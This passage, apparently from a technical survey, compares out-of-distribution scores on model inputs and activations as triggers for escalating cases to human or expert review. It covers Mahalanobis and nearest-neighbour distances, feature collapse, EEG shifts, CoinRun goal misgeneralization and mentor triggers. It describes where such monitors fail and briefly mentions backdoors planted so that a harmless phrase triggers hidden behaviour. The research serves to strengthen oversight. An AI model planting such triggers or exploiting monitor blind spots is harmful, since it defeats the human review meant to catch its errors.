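Directions that the classes share appear in both terms and roughly cancel. The second Gaussian serves the same purpose as the background model in the likelihood ratio for images. Using this second Gaussian raised the AUROC to 0.811.

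An example shows the effect of the subtraction. Let two equally common classes have means at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), each with a variance of 1 in both directions. The combined data then has a variance of 26 in the first direction and 1 in the second. The point (0, 0), halfway between the classes, has a squared distance of 25 from each, and (5, 5) has the same squared distance from the nearer class. But the relative score is 25 at (0, 0) and about −1 at (5, 5), the same as at the exact centre of a class. The relative score therefore detects inputs that fall between the known classes but misses a deviation of five standard deviations in a direction in which the classes do not differ, even if that is the kind of novelty an operator cares about.

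How much the relative score helps depends on the model's training. The table shows some of the AUROCs. The assistant requests come from a benchmark in which some users ask for things the assistant doesn't support. The bacteria data are DNA fragments from newly discovered classes.

| Model and task | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier trained from scratch, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
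| Fine-tuned Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| BERT before fine-tuning, assistant requests | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| BERT after fine-tuning, assistant requests | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| BERT after fine-tuning, bacteria | 0.559 | 0.720 |

After fine-tuning on the task, the plain distance does very well on the images and the assistant requests. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the directions that don't help distinguish the classes, leaving little for the subtraction to remove.

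More training can also make the plain distance worse. For a small network trained on the bacteria, the AUROC fell from 0.662 after 50,000 steps to 0.531 after 500,000, while accuracy on test data rose from 82% to 86%. An operator who replaces a model with a more accurate version therefore has to retest the trigger as well as refit it.

### Nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on a classifier's activations and found that the classes were not Gaussian. Their method makes no assumption about shape. It scales each vector to length 1, z = h/‖h‖, and uses the distance to the k-th closest reference vector as the novelty score:

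r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

The CIFAR-10 experiments use a k of 50. With a large k, a few stray reference cases can't make a strange input look familiar. The method has to store every reference vector, which takes about 10 gigabytes for ImageNet and ResNet-50 at four bytes per value, though modern search software can find neighbours among billions of vectors within milliseconds.

Papers on OOD detection often report the share of OOD inputs that a detector misses when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs and wrongly flag the other 5%. This share is called "FPR95" because ordinary inputs are treated as the positive class. The next table shows it for two scores on the same CIFAR-10 classifier.

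| OOD images | Missed by Mahalanobis | Missed by nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9% | 28% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 6% | 25% |
| Textures | 23% | 27% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 68% | 19% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 84% | 48% |
| Average | 38% | 29% |

The nearest-neighbour score is better on average, although the Mahalanobis score is better on three of the five sets, because the Mahalanobis score misses most of the images in the other two. A designer who had tested only on house numbers would have chosen the Mahalanobis score and then missed far more of the Places365 images than expected. Changing the classifier's training had a larger effect than changing the score. With contrastive training, which pulls activations of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, the nearest-neighbour score missed 11% of images on average and a Mahalanobis score missed 17%.

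Sun and colleagues found that the length normalization was essential. Müller and Hein later showed that it matters for Mahalanobis distance too. They compared two strong ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of images that people had checked by hand to confirm that they contain no ImageNet classes. With Mahalanobis distance, a Vision Transformer missed 31% of the images, while a more accurate SwinV2 model missed 58%.

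The difference came from the lengths of the activation vectors. In SwinV2, these lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, than they would if each class formed a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. As a result, an image scored as novel or ordinary depending on whether its vector was long or short, regardless of what it showed. Black or single-coloured pictures tend to produce small activations, so the detector often accepted them. Plain images also cause trouble for likelihood scores, but for a different reason. Scaling every vector to length 1 before computing the distance consistently improved the results across 44 ImageNet models.

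### Feature collapse

A distance measure on activations can't detect a new input that produces the same activations as a familiar one. For example, a model might compute f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ because its ordinary inputs lie near (0, 0) and (5, 0) and it only has to distinguish these two groups. The input (0, 100) is far from all the reference data, but the model maps both it and (0, 0) to 0, so no calculation on the activations can tell them apart. A range check on x₂ would catch the new input.

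*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates feature collapse, in which an unusual input can get the same activations as familiar ones. A network trained to separate two round clouds of points in a plane mapped the whole plane onto a line, so a point from a part of the plane with no training data landed on top of one of the classes.

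They proved that the training objective itself favours collapse in networks that feed their activations into a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. One term in the objective falls as the determinant of the matrix of similarities between training cases approaches zero, which happens when the activations line up. Ordinary classifiers don't have this term, but their training doesn't reward preserving x₂ either.

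The standard remedy is to make f roughly preserve distances. A bi-Lipschitz constraint requires constants 0 < K_L ≤ K_U such that, for all inputs x and x′,

K_L ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K_U ‖x − x′‖.

The lower bound rules out collapse. In the example, the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 100) are 100 apart but their activations are 0 apart, which violates the lower bound for any positive K_L. The upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the activations.

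Designers usually approximate the constraint with residual connections and spectral normalization. A layer with a residual connection outputs x + g(x), and spectral normalization limits the factor c by which g can stretch distances. If c is below 1, the layer multiplies any distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. These bounds become loose in a deep network. With c = 0.5, ten such layers guarantee only a factor between about 0.001 and 58. The constraint also can't hold exactly when a network compresses its input. The Wide ResNet that van Amersfoort and colleagues used turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 640, and any continuous map that reduces the number of values this way sends some different images to the same vector.

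### Does preserving distances help?

In the first results, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the new data, one method reached an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it. A second method reached 0.876 without it and 0.958 with it. The constraint may not explain the whole gain, because the unconstrained models used an older architecture, VGG-19, while the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet.

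In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) showed that a constrained network doesn't need a Gaussian process to detect novel inputs. They trained an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization, then fitted one Gaussian per class to its activations. After training on CIFAR-10, this method detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.979 and CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.913. The output probabilities of a standard network gave 0.944 and 0.894. An ensemble of five networks, which takes about five times as much computation, gave 0.977 and 0.921.

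Later evidence is less favourable. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) found that the constraint reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. The constraint improved detection on simple tasks such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue. It also made the classifiers worse at handling covariate shift, probably because a network that has to preserve everything also preserves misleading details. For example, retaining colour harmed digit classifiers when they were tested on coloured digits.

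Better training data helped more. When Charpentier and colleagues pretrained a network on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100, the AUROC of the method from van Amersfoort and colleagues rose from 0.82 to 0.90. This fits a basic weakness of the constraint. It ties distances between activations to distances between raw inputs, which are a poor measure of novelty for images. The constraint is still used in models built on Gaussian processes, as in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026).

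### How much novelty the activations contain

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier learns the features that separate its own classes, which may not be the features that separate those classes from everything else. They therefore see the problem with activation scores as more fundamental than the choice of formula. They measured two consequences of this problem.

Some new inputs produce activations that cannbe distinguished from those of ordinary inputs. To estimate how many, researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier given labelled activations from both ordinary and new data, and tested it on held-out cases. Real novelty detectors don't have these labels. The researchers reasoned that if even the oracle makes mistakes, no score based on the same activations can avoid them, so they called 1 minus the oracle's AUROC the irreducible error. They tested four ImageNet classifiers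 on three sets of new images, and on the harder sets the oracle could not cleanly separate new images from ordinary ones.

The oracle sets a limit only for linear rules on the layer it uses. Mahalanobis distance is a quadratic function of h and could in principle do better, and an earlier layer may contain information that the last one lacks. But in the comparison on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet's standard 1,000, all six practical scores performed worse than the oracle for every model.

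The second consequence is that irrelevant directions obscure the useful ones, as in Ren and colleagues' eigenvector analysis. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the ordinary and new data combined, and kept whichever number of them worked best, between 32 and 256. Using only these directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the Vision Transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

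A designer can't do this in practice, because choosing the directions requires examples of the novelty. The choice also doesn't generalize, since the 32 directions that worked well for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on wildlife and plant photographs. Relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to identify the irrelevant directions from ordinary data alone, but it improved detection little or not at all for the Vision Transformers.

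They also found that describing the ordinary activations more accurately made detection worse. Starting from the Mahalanobis model of ResNet-50's activations, they gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which turns the score into straight-line distance. As they did this, the model's detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved, even though its fit to ordinary data steadily worsened.

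A clear case of collapse is a small classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which labelled 95% of its test images correctly. Its activations for pictures of dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. The classifier can separate cats from airplanes and trucks by features such as fur and legs, which dogs also have.

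It is hard to guess in advance which differences between inputs will show up in a model's activations. Ponde and colleagues averaged the activations that Indian street scenes produced in two ImageNet classifiers, then measured how far other images differed from this average. Turkish street scenes differed clearly more than new Indian ones. But when they took the average for sleeping cats, standing cats fitted it about as well as other sleeping cats did. ImageNet gives cats the same label whatever their pose, so the classifiers were not trained to separate them by pose.

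Researchers compared the distance between two groups of sentences with the distance within each group in language models' activations. For GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio was 1.41 for computer science against Shakespeare, and 1.01 for hateful against other tweets about the 2020 US election. When the ratio is near 1, a distance score would barely separate the two groups. The model could still represent the difference in a few of its 2,880 activation values, with variation in the others masking it.

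### Larger models

Larger models trained on more varied data should collapse less, because they have to separate more things. Li and colleagues tested twelve models of increasing size and found that both kinds of error shrank, but slowly. The largest was a ViT-G/14 trained with DINOv2, which learns from a huge collection of unlabelled images. On ImageNet-OOD it still had an irreducible error of more than 5%, so even the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95. Practical scores were well below the oracle's, and choosing the right directions would have closed much of the gap. For large models, then, finding the novelty in the activations is a bigger problem than its absence.

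Some of the best results for large models may overstate how well the detectors work. The study used ready-made models, and several of the strongest had trained on ImageNet-21K before being fine-tuned on ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes. ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet-21K, so these models had already seen such images, and their detection scores rose sharply. The results are still useful to an operator who wants to flag requests outside a model's current job, as in the assistant benchmark, but they are weaker evidence about detecting inputs that are entirely new to the model.

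### Architecture and training

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores on two kinds of image classifier, a convolutional network trained from scratch (VGG-13) and a fine-tuned Vision Transformer. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by distances in CLIP, a separate model of images and text.

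For VGG-13, novelty scores based on the raw class scores did best on near-OOD images, but those based on the geometry of the activations matched or beat them as the images became less familiar. For the Vision Transformer, most of the best novelty scores measured how badly a low-dimensional summary of ordinary activations reconstructs a new vector. Mahalanobis distance was rarely among the best for either model. Its length-normalized version beat the plain one in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the Vision Transformer, but was also rarely among the best. In a further test on ImageNet models, the length-normalized version ranked first in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other score, while the plain version ranked first in 6%.

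The study links these differences to neural collapse (distinct from feature collapse), in which the training activations of each class bunch tightly around the class mean and the means spread out evenly. Models with similar geometry in this sense tended to have similar rankings of the 22 scores, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70.

The researchers then used eight measurements of this geometry to shortlist scores likely to work well on a model, without any OOD data. When they fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18, another convolutional network, the best shortlisted score fell short of the best available one by 55% to 80% less, on average, than the best single fixed choice did. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned Vision Transformers, the shortlists did about as well as random ones of the same size. An operator with a modern model therefore still has to test several scores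 on it, using novel cases like those expected in use.

One of their results suggests that the problem of irrelevant directions may be partly fixable. They kept only the main directions of variation in the ordinary data, without using any OOD images, and this improved Mahalanobis distance on VGG-13 in 50 of 64 comparisons. Even so, Mahalanobis distance was still not among the best scores.

### Vendi novelty scores

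Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace distance with diversity. A Vendi score is roughly the number of different items in a collection. Let X hold the N reference vectors of one class as rows, each scaled to length 1, and let ρ = XᵀX/N. The version they use for single classes is

VS₂(ρ) = 1 / Tr(ρ²),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If all the vectors are identical, the score is 1. If half point in one direction and half in a perpendicular one, it is 2. The novelty of a new case is the amount by which adding it to the class raises the logarithm of the score.

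Suppose a class has 99 identical vectors. Adding another copy leaves the score at 1, so the copy's novelty is 0. Adding a perpendicular vector instead makes ρ a diagonal matrix with entries 0.99 and 0.01. Then Tr(ρ²) = 0.9802, the score rises to about 1.02, and the new vector's novelty is about 0.02. One case changes the score less as the class grows, so the method multiplies the novelty by the class size, which gives about 2.

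To save time, the method keeps only the main direction of each class. It then adds up the novelty over the most likely classes, weighting each by the model's output probability, and sometimes subtracts a similar term for the whole dataset. Because of these weights, the score depends partly on output confidence as well as activation novelty.

On ImageNet, the Vendi score reached an AUROC of 0.885, averaged over three models and five sets of new images. A length-normalized version of relative Mahalanobis distance reached 0.868, and the nearest-neighbour score reached 0.791. With ResNet-50, classifying and scoring an image took 0.78 milliseconds with the Vendi score and 65 milliseconds with the relative Mahalanobis score. The Vendi score worked just as well with 1% of the training data, which helps operators who cannot store or access the full set.

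Most of the Vendi score's lead in accuracy seems to come from weighting by the output probabilities rather than from measuring diversity. When Pasarkar and Dieng gave the relative Mahalanobis score the same weighting, its average AUROC over the three models rose to 0.883. New classes that closely resemble familiar ones also remain hard to detect. On the hardest of the five sets, at a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images, the Vendi score missed 76% of the new images, compared with 83% for relative Mahalanobis distance and 89% for nearest neighbours.

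## When do the two signals disagree?

When an operator applies separate thresholds to an input score and an activation score, each case has one of four combinations of results. The table gives a mechanism and an example for each combination.

| | Activations look ordinary | Activations look new |
|---|---|---|
| Input looks ordinary | The case resembles the reference data, and the model processes it as usual. Example: a routine hand X-ray. | Familiar parts occur in an unfamiliar combination, and part of the network responds to the combination. Example: handwritten digits drawn at an unusual size. |
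| Input looks new | The model's layers discard whatever is unusual. Example: brightened pictures of digits. | The unusual feature also changes what the model computes for its task. Example: a brain recording made with a different reference electrode. |

The digit examples come from *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020), which altered handwritten digits in 15 ways. It compared several scores, including a density estimate on the pixels, based on an image's distances to all the reference images, and a distance score on the activations of a network trained to recognise letters. On brightened digits, the AUROC was 1.000 for the pixel score and 0.137 for the activation score. On resized digits, it was 0.050 for the pixel score and 0.798 for the activation score. Each score therefore tended to rate one kind of altered digit as more ordinary than the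 unaltered ones.

The activation score did better on 11 of the 15 alterations, but it had the advantage of being tuned on a validation set that included some anomalies. The researchers tuned the pixel score on ordinary images alone. They also show that in many dimensions this kind of pixel score measures little more than distance from the average image. A smaller digit has fewer bright pixels, which probably brings it closer to that average.

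The input determines the activations, so the two signals disagree because their scores summarize the case differently. Some disagreement is due to chance. If each threshold flags 5% of ordinary cases and the scores are independent, 9.5% of ordinary cases (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) will trigger exactly one of the two signals.

### New inputs with ordinary activations

Feature collapse is the extreme version of this combination. Milder versions appear in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026), a study of electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical activity in the brain. Bomatter and Gouk trained a classifier to separate normal from abnormal recordings, using data from over 2,300 patients at Temple University Hospital. They then altered the test recordings in ways that equipment or processing errors might, and measured how well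 each score separated the altered recordings from the originals.

The table shows the AUROCs for five alterations. The noise test, described earlier, runs a flow backwards and checks whether the result looks like proper noise. Likelihood comes from the same flow, and Mahalanobis distance uses the classifier's penultimate layer.

| Alteration | Likelihood (input) | Noise test (input) | Mahalanobis (activations) |
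|---|---|---|---|
| Different reference electrode | 0.950 | 0.998 | 0.851 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.942 | 0.775 |
| Sampling rate doubled | 0.143 | 0.989 | 0.654 |
| Activity below 8 Hz filtered out | 0.367 | 0.872 | 0.285 |
| Activity above 15 Hz filtered out | 0.016 | 0.990 | 0.541 |

All three scores detect a change of reference electrode. The noise test detects the filtering out of fast activity almost perfectly, but the activation score hardly changes, so the classifier's last layer apparently retains little information about fast activity. Filtering out slow activity makes the activations look more ordinary than those of untouched recordings, possibly because slow waves cause much of the usual variation in the activations, and removing them moves a recording's activations towards the average.

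The same filters gave similar results for a second classifier, which diagnosed dementia from recordings made at Chung-Ang University Hospital. Its activation score had an AUROC of 0.153 when slow activity was filtered out and 0.519 when fast activity was filtered out.

The two input scores can also give conflicting results. Recordings with fast activity missing almost always score as more ordinary than the originals on likelihood, because the smoother signals are simpler. An operator using likelihood would put these recordings in a different row of the two-by-two table from an operator using the noise test, so whether an input looks new depends on the score used.

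### Ordinary inputs with new activations

Suppose a model receives two yes-or-no features, and its reference data contain the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) equally often. One unit in the network computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 0 for all three inputs. The input (1, 1) makes it 1, so the unit fires for the first time.

The input (1, 1) passes simple input checks. Each of its feature values also occurs in the reference data, and its nearest reference input is at distance 1, the same distance that separates every reference input from its own nearest neighbour. But the unit's activation has a variance of 0 over the reference data, so computing the Mahalanobis distance would require dividing by zero. Designers avoid this by adding a small constant to each variance. With Bomatter and Gouk's constant of 0.00001, the squared distance is 1²/0.00001 = 100,000.

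An input score that accounts for the correlation between the features would also flag (1, 1). In input space, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the three reference inputs is 2 for each of those inputs and 8 for (1, 1).

In a prompt with thousands of tokens, nobody can estimate how often each combination of phrases occurs. But if the model has a unit that responds to a particular combination, monitoring that unit makes the combination easy to detect. Whether such a unit exists depends on what training rewarded. An attacker can also create one by training a backdoor into the model, so that a harmless-looking phrase triggers hidden behaviour.

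This sensitivity can also cause false alarms. If the same unit produces a value of only 0.01 on a harmless input, the squared distance is 0.01²/0.00001 = 10, which is more than three standard deviations. A unit that never fired on a small reference set may just respond to something uncommon, in which case the trigger would escalate many routine cases.

### CoinRun: one detector, two inputs

The detectors compared in the EEG study differ both in method and in whether they score inputs or activations, so the study can't show how much each contributes to the difference in results. The closest thing to a controlled comparison uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin.

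In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

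Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether escalation could fix this. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the end and a second, the expert, on levels with coins in random places. The first agent then played levels with misplaced coins. At every time step, a trigger determined whether the character took the first agent's action or the expert's. A run earned 10 points if the character reached the coin and 0 otherwise. They ran each experiment on 1,000 levels and compared triggers that escalated the same share of time steps.

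They began with triggers based on output confidence, such as the probability of the agent's preferred action. These mostly fired when the character had reached the right-hand wall, long after it had passed the coin. A trigger based on novelty ought to fire as soon as the coin appears in the wrong place, so they fitted Deep SVDD, the one-class method described earlier, to observations from the original levels. One version used the raw images, and the other used the agent's latent features (the activations of its penultimate layer).

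The latent version did clearly better than the raw version, which barely beat output confidence. A likely reason is that the coin takes up very few pixels, so differences in background, ground colour and monsters dominate the raw image. But escalating at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did about as well as the Deep SVDD triggers. The researchers also found no correlation between the coin's appearance and when the latent trigger fired.

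This comparison holds the game, agent, expert and type of detector constant, and in that setting latent features were more useful than raw images. It does not show that either detector detected the misplaced coin. The detectors also had different tasks, since the raw-image detector had to learn its own features from pixels, while the latent-feature detector started with features the agent had already learned.

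### Did the latent features contain the coin?

Trinh and colleagues trained two more triggers with reinforcement learning to find out how good a trigger could be. They trained these directly on the levels with misplaced coins and with access to the expert, an advantage real triggers don't have. Both did far better than the random trigger, and also better than letting the expert play alone.

The version with raw images escalated 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and 0% when it was absent. The version with latent features escalated 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to escalate near ledges rather than in response to the coin. Many levels had the coin on a ledge, so bringing in the expert there often led to the coin anyway.

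The researchers suggest that the agent's latent features do not represent the coin at all. Evidence for this comes from Langosco and colleagues, who found that a visible coin made no discernible difference to their agent's estimates of future reward at any stage of a level. During training the coin was always by the wall, so the agent could succeed without a separate representation of it.

The evidence is indirect, however. Reinforcement learning rewards any rule that gets the agent to the coin, and if ledges are a good enough guide, the agent may never learn to use a faint signal about the coin itself. A more direct test would be to train a probe to tell from the latent features whether a coin is on the screen. The result also concerns only the penultimate layer, and an earlier layer may still contain information that is missing there.

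A similar agent shows why the result may not generalize. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that had learned to find cheese near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network often went to the corner anyway, even though 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through it tracked the cheese's position.

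The researchers confirmed this by replacing these channels' activations with activations from another maze. The most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. A network can therefore represent an object that it does not reliably pursue.

Training probably explains at least part of the difference between the two agents. The cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five-square region, so the network benefited from locating it, whereas the coin was always next to the wall. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels made the CoinRun agent pursue it much more reliably. An agent trained that way presumably has to represent the coin, so its latent features might support a better trigger, although there would be fewer failures to catch.

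### Scoring better for the wrong reason

One trigger can outperform another without detecting anything relevant if it happens to fire at more useful times. Suppose a level lasts 100 steps, the character passes the coin during steps 41 to 45, and the expert's action in any one of those steps is enough to reach it. A trigger that escalates a random 10% of steps has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, chance of covering at least one of those five steps. A trigger that makes all ten of its escalations at the right-hand wall never covers any of them.

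The latent Deep SVDD trigger also fired throughout the level. Its lead over other triggers may therefore come from the timing of irrelevant changes in the picture, such as a new monster or a gap in the ground. An experimenter can separate detection from timing by comparing a trigger with a random one that fires equally often at each stage of the level.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in reinforcement learning, controls for timing by comparing anomalous cases with normal ones from the same point in a run. Even with this control, a good result can mislead. In a test with a stuck actuator, a part that no longer moves as commanded, the best detector was a density estimate on the observed states, which does not examine the commands. It did well because the fault quickly pushed the system into unusual states. *OOD-RL-Bench* cautions against concluding that such a detector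 identifies actuator faults. The detector would probably miss a fault that did not make the states unusual.

Kauffmann and colleagues found similar cases in images by measuring how much each pixel contributed to a novelty score and comparing this with the defects that people had marked. On photographs of zippers, their activation score had an AUROC of 0.924, against 0.614 for the pixel score. But the activation score responded mainly to the border between the fabric and the white background, not the opening in the zipper. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pixels behind the score matched the real defect at only about 0.18. The score might stop working if the factory changed the background.

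The researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's gestures. They found it in the pixel score too, so using the input instead of activations does not avoid it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) later reported that the effect is widespread in models trained without labels.

### Nineteen environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extends the CoinRun experiment into a benchmark called YRC-Bench. It has 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 simulated tasks for a robot arm. In each, a novice agent that has mastered the training tasks faces harder or different ones, and a trigger decides at every step whether the novice or an expert acts. The score subtracts a penalty for each step the expert takes and averages the results over a range of penalty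 sizes. The paper compares 23 methods.

In 15 of the 19 environments, triggers did better with the raw observations than with only the novice's hidden features or output probabilities. These triggers were of a different kind from those behind the seemingly opposite CoinRun result. They were policies trained by reinforcement learning in the test environments, with the expert available, like the two that escalated near the coin or near ledges. They learned from rewards which observations called for help, whereas a novelty detector relies on the observations being unusual.

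The result shows that the raw observations contained useful information that the novice's features lacked or made hard to extract, but it does not show that a novelty score on raw observations would find that information. The policies that used raw observations also passed them through a neural network of their own, so the comparison was largely between features learned for deciding when to escalate and features learned for playing. The difference was smaller in the grid mazes, where the observations are simple symbols.

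Danesh and colleagues also ran Deep SVDD, a novelty trigger, on every combination of raw observations, hidden features and output probabilities. They draw no general conclusion about which input suits it best, but they single out a maze with lava, where Deep SVDD on hidden features and output probabilities was one of the two methods that came closest to the trained policies. Triggers based on output confidence clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the benchmark's 19 environments. Random escalation was again hard to beat, and no method came first in more than three environments.

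The Deep SVDD results deserve some caution. The experiments used default values for all of its settings. Also, according to an appendix, the trigger hands control to the expert when the anomaly score is below the threshold, the reverse of the rule in the main text. If the experiments followed the appendix, the trigger escalated familiar cases and left the novice in charge of unfamiliar ones.

### Background and meaning in text

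The most useful evidence for text comes from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021), which separates two kinds of shift. It divides the features of a text into semantic features φ_s, which help to determine the correct label, and background features φ_b, which do not. In a film review, words of praise are semantic and the genre of the film is background. The paper calls a change in background features a background shift, which corresponds roughly to covariate shift. This happens, for example, when a classifier trained on film reviews receives book reviews.

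They compared perplexity under a language model, GPT-2, with the output confidence of a separate classifier, RoBERTa. Output confidence is not a distance between activations, so this comparison doesn't directly test the two signals in the two-by-two table. It does show how a model trained for one task can ignore part of its input. If the two kinds of features are independent and the background does not depend on the label, then

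p(y | x) = p(φ_s | y) p(y) / Σ p(φ_s | y′) p(y′),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. The background features appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel out. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore stays the same however strange the background is. The density of the whole text does not have this property, since p(x) = p(φ_s) p(φ_b).

The experiments mostly support this. Perplexity had the higher AUROC in 11 of 12 background shifts. For a classifier trained on short film reviews, perplexity detected reviews of local businesses with an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.575 for output confidence. The classifier still labelled 94.4% of the business reviews correctly, slightly more than of the film reviews, so a perplexity trigger would have escalated many reviews that the classifier labelled correctly. Output confidence had the higher AUROC in both semantic shifts, with 0.789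 against 0.602 for news articles.

The perplexity score failed to detect unusual texts that contained repetition. When the researchers appended "and true is true" five times to texts from a set of logic problems, the score's AUROC was only 0.196. Repeated words are easy to predict, so the altered texts looked more ordinary than the originals.

### The effect of fine-tuning

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) added the missing activation distances in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*. They measured Mahalanobis distance in RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning it as a classifier. The table shows AUROCs averaged over four dataset pairs for each kind of shift.

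| Score | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.743 | 0.610 |
| Output confidence | 0.655 | 0.778 |
| Mahalanobis, before fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.742 |
| Mahalanobis, after fine-tuning | 0.723 | 0.885 |

The two Mahalanobis rows are nearly a like-for-like comparison because they use the same formula and architecture. The fine-tuned network is the deployed model, and the original network acts as a separate encoder, so the original network's score belongs on the input side, although it is far from a score on raw text. On this reading, the input-side score was better at detecting new backgrounds, and the score on the deployed model's own activations was better at detecting new categories. Nearest-neighbour distances showed the same pattern.

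To see what fine-tuning removes, the researchers trained a classifier on short film reviews and tracked it through training. The long reviews they used as out-of-distribution (OOD) data averaged 230 tokens, against 19 for the short ones, so length alone would almost separate the two. As training went on, the classifier labelled test reviews more accurately, but probes became worse at recovering two general properties of a text from its activations: its length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Detection of the long reviews also declined.

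This is a correlation, but attempts to preserve the original features support a causal explanation. The most effective method trained only the final classification layer first and then fine-tuned the whole network. At thresholds that accept 95% of ordinary texts, it reduced the share of missed background shifts from 81% to 60% but raised the share of missed semantic shifts from 34% to 42%. A designer who wants the deployed model's activations to reflect style and format as well as content may therefore have to accept weaker detection of new categories.

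### How few direct comparisons there are

Few studies run the same novelty detector on both a deployed model's raw input and its activations. Trinh and colleagues did so in one game, where neither version clearly beat chance. Chen and colleagues used the same detector throughout but compared two networks, each with only 110 million parameters. The EEG study from August 2026 tests all its scores on the same altered recordings, but it computes its input and activation scores with different methods.

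Some researchers assume an answer without testing it. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) built a failure detector for robots that learn from demonstrations, partly using a novelty score on the activations that a robot's control network computes from camera images and joint positions. They write that anomalies in these activations indicate failures better than anomalies in the raw observations do. But their main comparison includes no detector on raw images, and the two rival observation-based detectors also use the network's activations. The comparison can therefore show which of these activation scores works best for a robot, but not whether any of them beats a score on the raw images.

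## Does novelty predict that the model will be wrong?

Operators usually escalate an unusual case because they fear the model's answer is wrong. Researchers have criticized out-of-distribution detection on two nearly opposite grounds. Li and colleagues object that activation scores and output confidence don't estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution, and they want detectors that do. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) objects to the goal of detecting such inputs. It argues that a monitor exists to stop wrong answers, and that unfamiliar inputs are only a proxy for them.

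They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it answers correctly. If Ω(x) is the correct answer to x, the scope is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

A perfect out-of-model-scope detector flags every input outside D_f and nothing else. A perfect OOD detector flags every input from outside the training distribution. The OOD detector therefore accepts familiar inputs that the model gets wrong and flags new inputs that it gets right. (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" differently, for inputs whose activations lack the features the model relies on.)

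Guérin and colleagues add that nobody can say exactly where OOD begins. They brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Any of these steps could count as the start of OOD, but it is usually clear whether the classifier has labelled a given photograph correctly.

### Which criticism fits escalation

Suppose the model errs on a case with probability p and the reviewer with probability q. If an error costs L and a review costs c, escalation pays when

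(p − q) L > c.

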